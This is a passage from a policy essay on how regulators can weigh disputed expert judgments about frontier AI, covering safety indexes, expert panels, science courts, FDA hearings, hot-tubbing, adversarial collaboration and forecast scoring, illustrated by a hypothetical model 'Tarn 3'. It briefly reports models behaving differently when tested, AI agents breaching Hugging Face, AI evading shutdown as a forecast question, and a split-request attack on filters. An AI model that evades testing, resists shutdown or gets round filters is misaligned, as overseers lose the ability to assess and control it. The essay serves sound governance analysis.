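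Harshness shared by all reviewers distorts the grades more than the ranking. If every reviewer marks every company half a grade too low, the order stays the same. The ranking is distorted if reviewers are harsher on some companies than on others. One indicator measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a company whose leaders sincerely think those risks are small will lose marks for saying so. The Index criticises Mistral's leadership for downplaying frontier risk. The two sides disagree partly about whether that is a safety failing or a difference of opinion.

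Averaging also hides disagreement. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. FLI could publish the range of grades without naming anyone.

Independent reviewers also can't make up for missing evidence. FLI acknowledges it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. FLI stopped collecting evidence for the summer edition on 3 June, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the grades don't reflect how the company handled that dispute. The Index also mostly grades companies' practices, so a careful developer could earn a good grade and still release a model that turns out to be dangerous.

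### Panels that share members and sources

These bodies are not independent of one another, so agreement among several of them gives a regulator less assurance than it otherwise would. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran sits on the UN panel and helped write the report. Yi Zeng also helped write the report and reviews companies for the Index. Krueger and another Index reviewer, Tegan Maharaj, belong to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The UN panel also cited the International AI Safety Report when it warned about developers' self-assessment.

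Expert panels in a small field will inevitably share members, and the view they agree on may well be correct. But by the formula used earlier for the Fable letter, three panels whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would be worth only one and a half independent opinions. Before treating a panel's report as a second opinion, a regulator should check how many of its members and references also appear in the first.

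### Tasks that suit a standing panel

These panels are best at summarising published knowledge. According to Mila, the UN panel's co-chairs described their report as a common baseline for governments everywhere. Most governments don't have the technical staff to write one themselves. A summary can also help regulators ask better questions. The preliminary report explains that models may recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. A regulator assessing Tarn 3 could cite that finding and ask Tarn how its testers checked for it, without having to prove that the problem exists.

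Summaries go out of date quickly, however. The UN panel's next annual report is for a meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it will grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in that time. Findings about what the best model can't do will probably be out of date by then, though findings about how to test models may still hold.

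Standing panels are also well suited to reviewing incidents. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief on the Hugging Face breach, describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel is more worried that agents may acquire their own goals from the way developers now train them. The brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents, and doesn't predict a severe loss of control. It was useful and came out within months of the incident, but the breach was already over, and no decision about releasing a model depended on it.

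The UN panel would be a poor choice for judging an unreleased model within weeks. Its mandate is to analyse existing research, and there may be almost none on a new model. It also can't compel a developer to provide access. If it asked Tarn for confidential test results, Tarn could reasonably object that employees of Google DeepMind and Meta would see them. The International AI Safety Report and the Index rely on similar evidence and have no more power to demand access. The EU panel could ask for a developer's information and trigger an investigation, but the Commission would still have to organise the testing and make the decision.

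Experts can reach a judgment quickly once the evidence is ready. For the winter Index, FLI gave its reviewers files on eight companies on 10 November 2025 and closed the grading ten days later, though compiling the files and surveying the companies had taken much longer. For an urgent release, a regulator could therefore draw on a standing panel whose members had already published declarations of interest and signed confidentiality agreements. It could pick five members with no tie to the developer or its competitors, and have a government testing institute run the experiments they request. Choosing them might take a few days instead of the months Pointer needed, which would leave the rest of the time for assessing the model.

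## Holding an adversarial hearing before neutral judges

In an adversarial hearing, committed experts argue the case and people with no stake in it judge. Kantrowitz's science court is the best-known design for such a hearing on a scientific dispute. Jurs recounts that Kantrowitz distrusted the usual alternative, the advisory committee, because its members often had preconceived ideas and lacked public accountability. A hearing can use experts who have taken sides, because each side has a reason to look hard for the other's mistakes. Only the judges have to be neutral, and a regulator can probably find three neutral judges more easily than a whole field of neutral experts.

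### How the science court would have worked

A White House task force chaired by Kantrowitz published the details in *Science Court Experiment* (1976). The organisers would first reduce a policy dispute to questions of fact. They would then invite interested groups to propose how they would argue each side, and choose the advocates much as an agency chooses contractors. The judges would be established scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the evidence but had not worked on it. A disinterested referee would run the proceedings.

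Each side would write down the facts it relied on, and its opponents would accept or challenge each statement. The challenged statements would go to a public hearing, where the advocates would argue them and cross-examine each other. The judges would publish the unchallenged statements, their findings on the disputed ones, and the points on which the evidence was too thin for a finding. Their report would have no legal standing (Banks, 1980, *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*), so the officials who had convened the court would still make the decision.

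In the Tarn 3 case, both sides might accept that the model broke into the test network in 12 of 20 runs, but disagree about whether that network resembles a real company's. The judges would have to rule only on that question, and computer security specialists who had never worked on AI could do that.

Critics said that adversarial procedure rewards winning over finding the truth and is expensive. Some feared that the public would treat the judges' report as final and that researchers with minority views would lose their funding. Richard Talbott saw a contradiction in the choice of judges, since anyone competent to understand a technical dispute has probably already formed a firm view of it. Judge Pointer's panel on breast implants is some evidence against this. Its four members had never studied silicone and still reached conclusions that later reviews shared, though they needed two years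 to do so.

### Why nobody tested it at full scale

In September 1976 about 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to debate the plan. Mazur recalls that the anthropologist Margaret Mead came as its best-known critic and ended up endorsing a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of the main scientific societies had endorsed one too. Jimmy Carter had supported the general idea as a candidate, but after he became president that month, his administration let it drop. Kantrowitz said this was because neither the politicians nor their scientific advisers wanted an institution that they might find hard to control.

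The science court's best chance of a real test came in Minnesota, where utilities were planning a high-voltage power line across the west of the state. Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court in 1977, and a mediator opened talks between the utilities and the line's opponents, but by the spring of 1978 the talks had failed without an agreement to hold one. Supporters of the idea said the dispute had already gone too far. Banks concluded that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions while the argument was still among scientists, but not once it had spread to the public. The general question of whether AI threatens humanity is well past that point, though the narrower question of whether Tarn's test network is realistic probably isn't.

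Kantrowitz claimed that the mere threat of a science court had some success. By his account, it brought together the parties to a dispute over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and professional societies then changed their advice.

Small versions were held at universities on subjects such as the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York and the "Star Wars" missile defence system. Mazur noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into it. That reluctance seriously weakens a voluntary procedure. Tarn has nothing to gain from letting critics question its engineers if it can release its model without permission, but if it needs the regulator's approval first, refusing a hearing would only delay the release.

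### The FDA's Public Board of Inquiry

The FDA's Public Board of Inquiry, which the agency used twice, was the nearest thing to a working science court. It dealt with products that needed approval and consisted of three scientists from outside the agency, two of them chosen from lists that the parties had drawn up. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, described the Board in *Hearing Procedures for the Resolution of Scientific Issues* (1985) as a mixture of a scientific meeting and a trial, with a reduced role for lawyers. The Board's decision took effect unless the FDA commissioner overturned it.

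The first case concerned aspartame, a sweetener made by G. D. Searle. The FDA approved it for dry foods in 1974. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how certain amino acids damage the brain, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected and gave up their right to a formal hearing in return for a Board. The FDA then found problems in Searle's research records, and auditing the main studies delayed the Board for years.

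According to GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), Searle, the objectors and the FDA's own food bureau each nominated five people, and the acting commissioner chose one member from each list: a nutritional biochemist, a pathologist and a neuroanatomist. He asked them whether aspartame might cause brain damage, whether it might cause brain tumours in rats, and whether the FDA should therefore allow it. The last question mixed science with policy, and the Administrative Conference later advised agencies to keep the two apart as far as possible.

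After a three-day hearing in early 1980, the Board took eight months to decide. It agreed with Searle and the food bureau about brain damage. A 60-kilogram adult would have had to drink about 24 litres of sweetened beverage at one sitting to reach the blood level of concern for pregnant women.

On tumours, the Board agreed with Olney. One of Searle's two-year studies had given rats four different doses, with these results:

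| Group | Rats | Brain tumours | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aspartame | 120 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Lowest dose | 80 | 4 | 5.0% |
| Second dose | 80 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Third dose | 80 | 5 | 6.3% |
| Highest dose | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

The tumour rate doesn't rise steadily with the dose. The Board combined the two lower-dose groups into one (3.1%) and the two higher-dose groups into another (4.4%), which made it look as though more aspartame meant more tumours. The food bureau objected that scientists should analyse a study as they designed it, because regrouping the data afterwards makes a false pattern more likely.

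A simpler comparison is between treated and untreated rats. If the 13 tumours had fallen at random among all 440 rats, the untreated group would have had one or none about 9% of the time. That is weak evidence that aspartame causes tumours, but it doesn't rule that out, and the law required Searle to establish a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The Board also discounted a second study because 3.5% of its untreated rats had brain tumours, a rate it called "bizarre". It withdrew the approval until Searle had done more tests.

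### The commissioner's reversal

Searle, the food bureau and Olney all filed written objections, which exposed a clear mistake. The Board had written that two treated rats died with tumours at 8 and 16 weeks, a sign that aspartame might make tumours appear early, but the records showed that they died at about 69 and 76 weeks. Five FDA scientists reviewed the tumour question for a new commissioner and agreed that the Board had made errors, but three of them still thought Searle had not shown that aspartame was safe. The FDA's statisticians calculated that Searle's studies had only a 27.9% chance of detecting a 5% increase in the tumour rate. Two of the other scientists later told GAO that the very high doses made up for the small number of rats.

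In July 1981 the commissioner accepted the Board's findings on brain damage, rejected its findings on tumours and approved aspartame. He explained his reasons at length in FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981). He thought the Board had underestimated how often these rats develop brain tumours without aspartame. The National Cancer Institute had found tumours in 8 of 368 untreated rats of the same strain (2.2%), close to the 7 in 356 (2.0%) among the untreated rats in Searle's studies combined. He also cited a new Japanese study as additional support, which defeated much of the purpose of holding a hearing because, as he acknowledged, the participants had not had a chance to criticise the study.

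GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressed the commissioner to approve aspartame and concluded that the FDA had followed its procedures, but it did not judge the science. The objectors could still reasonably complain that three outside scientists had ruled for them on tumours, and that the head of an agency whose own bureau had argued against them then overruled that decision. A commissioner needs some power to correct a Board that gets basic facts wrong, but that power would be harder to abuse if the commissioner had to answer the Board's findings one by one. The Board could also have sent the parties a draft of its decision, and someone would surely have noticed that it had the rats' ages wrong.

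The second Board met in 1983 to consider Depo-Provera, an injected contraceptive already in use abroad. In 1984 it advised against approval, and the FDA did not approve the drug for contraception until 1992.

The Administrative Conference reported that some analysts thought the two cases had confirmed the idea of a science court, while others thought the opinions weren't worth what they cost. A study it commissioned found that management problems, which agencies could fix, had greatly increased the costs or delays. The Conference recommended more experiments, with a chairperson appointed from the start, more administrative help and better records. The two cases show that outside scientists will sometimes rule against both a company and the agency that convened them, but two cases are too few to settle whether the procedure works.

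Mazur would leave out the judges. In the trials he knew of, nobody could resolve the claims still in dispute at the end with the existing data, so judges would have had nothing to decide. The aspartame case suggests a reason to keep them. The FDA had to approve or reject the sweetener despite the gaps in the data, and someone had to decide whether the evidence met the legal standard.

### What cross-examination can correct

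Cross-examination is good at exposing vague claims, overstated conclusions and hidden payments, such as the $500 that the lawyers in the breast implant case discovered, but it depends on an opponent who recognises the error. *Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier, 2014) describes the murder trial of Sally Clark, an English lawyer whose two baby sons had died suddenly. A paediatrician testified that the chance of two such natural deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million, a figure he got by squaring the chance of one, 1 in 8,543.

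This calculation is valid only if the two deaths are independent, but genes or conditions at home might make a second death more likely. If the chance of a second death after a first were 1 in 100, the combined figure would be about 1 in 850,000. Nobody caught the mistake at the trial, and several appeal judges also missed it. Clark spent more than three years in prison. An expert who multiplied the failure rates of Tarn's two filters could make the same error, and a lawyer who didn't know to ask about shared causes would miss it.

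Cross-examination also doesn't easily reveal a bias that the expert is unaware of. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. Because the researchers assigned the experts to sides, lawyers' choice of sympathetic experts can't explain the result.

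An expert with this bias can sincerely swear that the fee made no difference, so it is more useful to ask how the expert scored each item and to have someone who doesn't know which side is paying rescore the file. Tarn's regulator could do this with transcripts of attempted break-ins if Tarn's engineers and its critics disagreed about which attempts had succeeded.

In a real dispute, each side also picks its witnesses. Suppose experts' honest estimates of some danger average 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each side consults ten experts and calls the most favourable one, the judges will on average hear estimates of about 15% and 45% and think the field is deeply divided, although about two-thirds of experts are between 20% and 40%. Questioning the witnesses about their reasoning would not reveal this, so the judges should require each side to say how many experts it consulted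 and what they thought.

Some problems fall outside what a hearing can examine. The aspartame objectors presented a photograph of animal feed containing large lumps of a test substance, which suggested that the rats could have eaten around them. The Board replied that it couldn't inspect the quality of every study, and that the earlier audits had dealt with such questions. This was reasonable for a three-day hearing, but it made the result depend on the audits.

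### Expert testimony in *Musk v. Altman*

A court heard expert testimony on AI risk in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to trial in California. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, claimed that it had broken its promise to remain a nonprofit. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*, his only expert on the technology was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* that Russell charged $5,000 an hour. He had also co-founded an association for safe and ethical AI, so he had a prior commitment to AI safety as well as a fee.

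OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell. She ruled on his four opinions separately in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She allowed him to say that AI is a powerful technology, that it carries substantial risks without more work on controlling it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the dangers. She excluded his opinion that the risks, if not adequately addressed, could become "potentially catastrophic". Russell had cited other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own. Gonzalez Rogers held that an expert can't simply pass on what others have said, and that unsupported probabilities could unfairly prejudice the jury.

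There was some confusion about whose estimates these were. Local News Matters reported that at a hearing earlier that month, OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Russell himself a risk estimate of 1% to 3% a year over ten years, which would add up to between 10% and 26%. The ruling means only that an opponent can't usefully question a witness about a number the witness won't defend, and such estimates could still be right. An AI regulator should likewise ask experts for their own estimates and reasons, not for a survey of famous people's estimates.

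The trial never tested Russell's views in depth. He had offered no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices, and Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." On 18 May the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The case therefore shows how a judge screens testimony about AI risk, but we can learn little from it about whether a court could assess that risk correctly.

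### A hearing on Tarn 3

Tarn would argue for release, but it is harder to find someone to argue against it. A rival developer would have the skill, but would profit from a delay and would learn about Tarn's technology. A safety charity would be willing, but might argue for the widest possible ban even if the evidence supported only a narrow restriction. The regulator could instead follow the task force and invite proposals, then hire a team of security testers to make the best honest case against release. Murrie's experiment suggests that this role would commit the testers to one side, but everyone would know which side. In the Fable dispute, Amazon and Anthropic could have argued the two sides right away, since each already had the relevant results.

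A court can question a developer's leaders under oath, as it did with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in the Musk trial. The task force's plan gave the science court no such power. A regulator would need a law letting it summon witnesses, or it could make attendance a condition of approval. The advocates should be able to name the engineers they want to question, because otherwise Tarn would send its most reassuring spokesperson. An oath discourages witnesses from lying, but it doesn't help when they sincerely believe something with too much confidence.

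Kantrowitz wanted hearings to be public, but that would be dangerous if the evidence included a working method of getting past the filters. The judges could hear that part in private, with an opposing advocate who had signed a confidentiality agreement and had no link to a rival. They could then publish their finding without the method. They should rule on each request for secrecy separately, since Tarn might also want to hide results that were merely embarrassing. In the Musk case, Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of one set of requests to seal documents and let Musk black out a single sentence.

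Money would also matter. Suppose each side's case contains ten errors, and Tarn can afford to find eight of its opponent's while the opponent finds only three of Tarn's. The judges would think Tarn's case was much stronger, although the two were equally bad. Equal speaking time wouldn't correct this, because most errors are found during preparation. Searle paid for new clinical studies while the aspartame case was pending and relied on them at the hearing. But Olney won on the tumour question with far smaller resources, after finding the tumour counts in the FDA's files. Access to Tarn's test records might therefore help its opponents more than a bigger budget, though they would still need enough money to analyse what they found.

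Judges who ask their own questions and order their own tests would also depend less on the better-funded side. Sevier reports from a series of experiments that litigants preferred a science court that combined adversarial argument with features of inquisitorial systems, in which judges lead the evidence-gathering. They also thought it more accurate and legitimate than other proposals. Formal hearings can also help a regulator that has its own conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, adopted sworn testimony and cross-examination. A study cited by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1999) concluded that it did so because of fears that promotion would influence its safety judgments. The Commerce Department, which is supposed to promote American AI while testing it, might also benefit from formal hearings.

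The hearing can be short. The aspartame Board heard its witnesses in three days and spent most of 1980 writing its decision. A regulator with three weeks could limit the hearing to two or three disputed claims, have both sides exchange written statements in the first week, and require the judges to send out a short draft within days of hearing the last witness.

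## Having opposing experts identify where they disagree

In a hearing, each side has good reason to attack the other's mistakes but little reason to acknowledge which of the other's claims are right. In two other procedures, experts committed to opposing views work together to identify which claims are right. In concurrent evidence, a court procedure, opposing experts testify together and question each other under the judge's direction. In adversarial collaboration, which comes from psychology, opponents agree in advance on a test or question that could change their minds. Both procedures can use conflicted experts, as long as someone neutral is in charge.

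### Concurrent evidence

Australian tribunals began experimenting with concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing", in the 1970s. Several major courts formally adopted it in the 2000s, mainly because judges thought expert witnesses had become too partisan. *Merton and the Hot Tub* (Edmond, 2009) describes the usual steps. Experts from the same field first meet, usually without lawyers, and write a joint report on where they agree, where they disagree and why. Court rules forbid them to follow any instruction to avoid agreement. At the trial they take the oath together, and the judge leads a discussion in which they explain their views, comment on each other's and sometimes ask each other questions. The lawyers then cross-examine them.

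England added a similar procedure to its court rules in 2013. Under the English rule, which Jackson (2016) sets out in *Concurrent Expert Evidence*, the judge may finish by summarising the experts' positions on an issue and asking them to confirm or correct the summary. An AI regulator should do the same, so that the experts can catch a misunderstanding before it affects the decision.

### What judges, lawyers and experts thought of it

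Courts in Manchester began a two-year pilot in 2010, limited to cases where both sides consented. Most of the cases settled before trial. Judge David Waksman, who led the pilot, wrote in an appendix to Jackson's lecture, without giving figures, that practitioners in the cases that reached trial usually agreed the procedure had saved time and money without making the trial less fair.

The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016) reports survey responses from 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 expert witnesses. The table shows how many answered yes to each question.

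| Did concurrent evidence... | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| improve the quality of expert evidence? | 83% | 84% | 60% |
| save hearing time? | 100% | 56% | 73% |
| help the court decide disputed points? | 100% | 94% | 71% |
| save the parties money? | 33% | 28% | 45% |

The procedure may save time in court without saving money because it takes more preparation, especially by the judge. The samples are also tiny. Only 14 judges responded, so 83% must be ten out of twelve or five out of six. The experts split 44% to 42% on whether experts gave evidence more neutrally, which was the original aim in Australia. Lawyers and experts also remembered the sessions differently. Three-quarters of the lawyers said the judge had alternated which expert answered first, but only 39% of the experts did, though the two groups may have been describing different cases.

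Edmond had already complained that support for the procedure rested largely on judges' impressions. He pointed out that judges benefit most, since the procedure shortens trials and makes decisions easier, while the parties take on much of the extra work. In more than fifty interviews in New South Wales, he found that experts generally liked the procedure and lawyers tended not to. One expert said it had raised clients' costs by 150%. Edmond found little evidence that it reduces partisanship.

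The English survey partly addresses his objection because it also asked lawyers and experts, but it still collected only impressions. A judge who says a one-day session would otherwise have taken a week is guessing about a trial that never happened. Neither the survey nor the pilot measured whether judges reached the right answer more often.

### The more confident expert

A barrister told Edmond that "the force of the personality rather than the logic of the evidence" might win. Some English experts had seen something like this. One, who had no warning that the judge would use the procedure, reacted by talking more while the opposing expert talked less. Another reported that an expert had deferred to a more senior colleague. The barrister Alex Gunning replied that an expert who would be overpowered in a joint session would probably do badly under cross-examination too. He is partly right,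 but it is easier to stand up to a lawyer who knows less about the subject than to a famous colleague who may know more. In frontier AI, that colleague may also run a laboratory where the other expert hopes to work.

The regulator can reduce this risk by having both experts write down their answers before they meet, and by alternating who speaks first. It should also have a neutral person draft the joint statement. One of Edmond's interviewees always offered to write the joint report and was amazed that opponents agreed, because "you take control of the whole process".

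Waksman found that parties were uncomfortable with the procedure when they seriously doubted an expert's independence, and that ordinary cross-examination was still necessary in those cases. In a dispute over frontier AI, parties could have such doubts about nearly every expert. The regulator should therefore question the experts about their ties separately and keep the joint session for technical points.

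### Adversarial collaboration

The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published a protocol for adversarial collaboration in 2001. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about why people often think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Mellers acted as arbiter.

Under their protocol, the opponents design a study together. Each says beforehand which results would change their mind and how they would interpret a result they didn't expect. The arbiter settles disputes about the design, controls the data and records these predictions so that nobody can misremember them. The protocol assumes that the first study will be inconclusive, so each side may propose another after seeing the results. The two sides publish together, with separate comments on anything they still dispute. If one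 side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted their results differently after three experiments, but readers could see which predictions had failed.

### A two-month argument about AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023, to follow up a larger forecasting tournament (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject.

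Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material and argued online. They also held one-to-one video calls, most of them with a moderator, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

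The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

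The participants and researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's estimates. They came up with about 250 ideas. For each of the most promising, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and how likely they would then consider a catastrophe. The researchers calculated the corresponding estimate for a "no". The table shows some of the questions that mattered most.

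| Question | Group | Chance of yes | Risk of catastrophe if yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named AI safety researchers say they have halved their own estimates? | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory? | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
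| The same METR question | Sceptical | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | Sceptical | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | Sceptical | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row may not describe any one person. The METR question was among the best at bringing the groups together, but the researchers calculated that its answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Even the question each person found most informative would remove only about 5% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and 10% of the median sceptic's.

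This is partly because someone whose current estimate is *p* can't consistently expect more than a *p*/*q* chance of later raising it to *q*. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Anyone that confident will think any given piece of evidence is unlikely to change their mind much, whether or not they are right.

Both groups would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds, meaning safety researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. An AI regulator should therefore choose testers whom both sides trust before running an expensive test, or one side may ignore the result.

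The project was better at showing what the dispute was about, and much of it was about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

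These 22 people don't represent experts in general, because the researchers chose them for their disagreement. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

### Questions that time has answered

The project began more than three years ago, and its minor question of whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 has in effect been answered. The median sceptic had put the chance at 20% and the median concerned participant at 10%. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude had settled the decades-old problem with a counterexample. Both groups had expected such an advance to hardly change their estimates of catastrophe. If it happened, the sceptics' median would be 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%,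 almost exactly the same as at the end of the project.

The questions in the table run until 2030, and none has a clear answer yet. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems showed some of the skills in the METR question, but the break-in doesn't show that AI can copy itself and survive attempts to shut it down. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers in the first question, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", so he seems unlikely to halve his estimate soon.

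### A joint statement by rival forecasters

Two of the best-known forecasts about AI appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* described a future in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the joint statement that followed. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and the other authors revised it until they all accepted it.

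The statement lists 11 points of agreement. Among other things, both sides want independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems regularly and governments to hire more technical experts, and both oppose letting today's AI control critical systems. A regulator can act on these points without first deciding which side is right about the future.

The main dispute is about what happens once AI can do AI research. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, calls this dispute "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to overcome the limits, such as a shortage of real-world data, that the other side thinks will slow it down. If both sides expect much the same until self-improvement begins, no test today is likely to settle the dispute.

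Opponents can also agree on something false. Both sides predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Claude's counterexample appeared roughly a year after the statement. Because the statement didn't define "science" or "independently", it is unclear whether the counterexample refutes the prediction. Mathematics may not count as science, and the discovery may not count as independent, since Anthropic's researchers checked the argument.

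### A sample joint statement on Tarn 3

Suppose Tarn's safeguards engineer says the filters on Tarn 3 are good enough for release, and an outside security researcher says they aren't. The regulator has each of them write down an estimate, then arranges a meeting with a neutral chair. The chair drafts a statement of where they disagree, and both experts sign it.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Agreed | Ten skilled attackers with ordinary accounts spent 200 hours each on the release version, and none got it to break into the test network. None of them tried splitting an attack into small requests from several accounts. |
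| Disputed | How often a split attack would succeed. The engineer says 2% of attempts and the critic says 20%. |
| Reasons | The engineer says the filters can link related accounts. The critic says attackers can hide the links, and that each request would look harmless by itself. |
| Test | A government laboratory will make 40 split attacks in one week, using testers whom both experts accept. An attack succeeds if Tarn 3 breaks into the test network within 24 hours. |
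| Meaning of the result | If two or fewer succeed, the critic will withdraw the 20% estimate. If five or more succeed, the engineer will withdraw the 2% estimate. If three or four succeed, the laboratory will make 40 more attempts. |
| For others to decide | How many criminals would try this method, and what success rate is acceptable. |

The test separates the two estimates well. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance of five or more successes is about 0.1% if the engineer is right, and the chance of two or fewer is about 0.8% if the critic is right. Forty repetitions of the same trick would not be independent, so the testers should vary their methods.

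The second agreed fact may be the most valuable line in the statement. Without it, readers would take 2,000 hours of failed attacks as strong evidence about a method nobody had tried. The engineer might not have volunteered this fact, but would find it hard to deny with the critic present.

### How these procedures fail

Experts can agree on something too vague to be useful. Tarn's engineer and the critic could both sign a statement that the filters are "robust but not perfect", which would be true of almost any filter. The Civil Justice Council warns that joint reports can show agreement where there is none. Edmond adds that experts may have their own reasons to agree in private, such as avoiding cross-examination or protecting their profession. The chair should ask each expert separately what the agreed sentence rules out. If one says it rules out a success rate above 1% and the other says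 above 30%, they have not agreed. The regulator should also keep their original estimates, so it can see who changed theirs and ask why.

Experts can also restate an old dispute in new words. Suppose an engineer and a critic stop arguing about whether filters are "adequate" and agree that the filters block all "realistic" attackers. They still disagree if the engineer means a bored teenager and the critic means a well-funded criminal gang. The statement should instead specify the attacker's skill, time and money. Even a precise question may not be enough. Rosenberg and colleagues note that if an AI resisted being shut down, a sceptic might picture a harmless technicality and a concerned participant something much more alarming. Each side should therefore give an example of what it would count as a "yes".

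Sometimes the experts can't agree on any test. The critic may say that a failed attack proves nothing because a better attacker might succeed, while the engineer may dismiss every successful attack as unrealistic. Neither can then name a result that would change their mind. An expert may have good reason to refuse a test, since it may measure the wrong thing, so the regulator should ask each expert to suggest a better one. If they still can't agree, the regulator should choose a test and publish both experts' objections before running it.

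## Collecting probabilities and weighting experts by their record

Forty attacks could settle the dispute over Tarn's filters, but no test before release can show how many criminals will use the model or how long the filters will last. For those claims, the regulator has to ask experts for estimates. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this, in which experts answer the same precisely worded questions, usually with probabilities, and a fixed procedure combines their answers. If the regulator already knows some of the answers, or soon will, it can check which experts tend to be right and rely on that record instead of their titles or employers.

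### Scoring a single forecast

Forecasts of yes-or-no events are usually measured by the Brier score, which is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the expert gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who gives an 80% chance that someone will get past Tarn's filters within a month scores 0.04 if someone does and 0.64 if nobody does. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

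Experts get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an expert believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A Tarn engineer who believes 30% but says 10% can expect to score 0.04 worse. That penalty is trivial to someone with a large shareholding, so scoring works only on experts who care about their record or would lose influence if it were poor.

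The score on one forecast means little, because a good forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five. Over many forecasts, the regulator can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. But if a quarter of all filters fail in their first month, someone who always says 25% is perfectly calibrated even though their forecasts don't distinguish strong filters from weak ones.

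### The Delphi method

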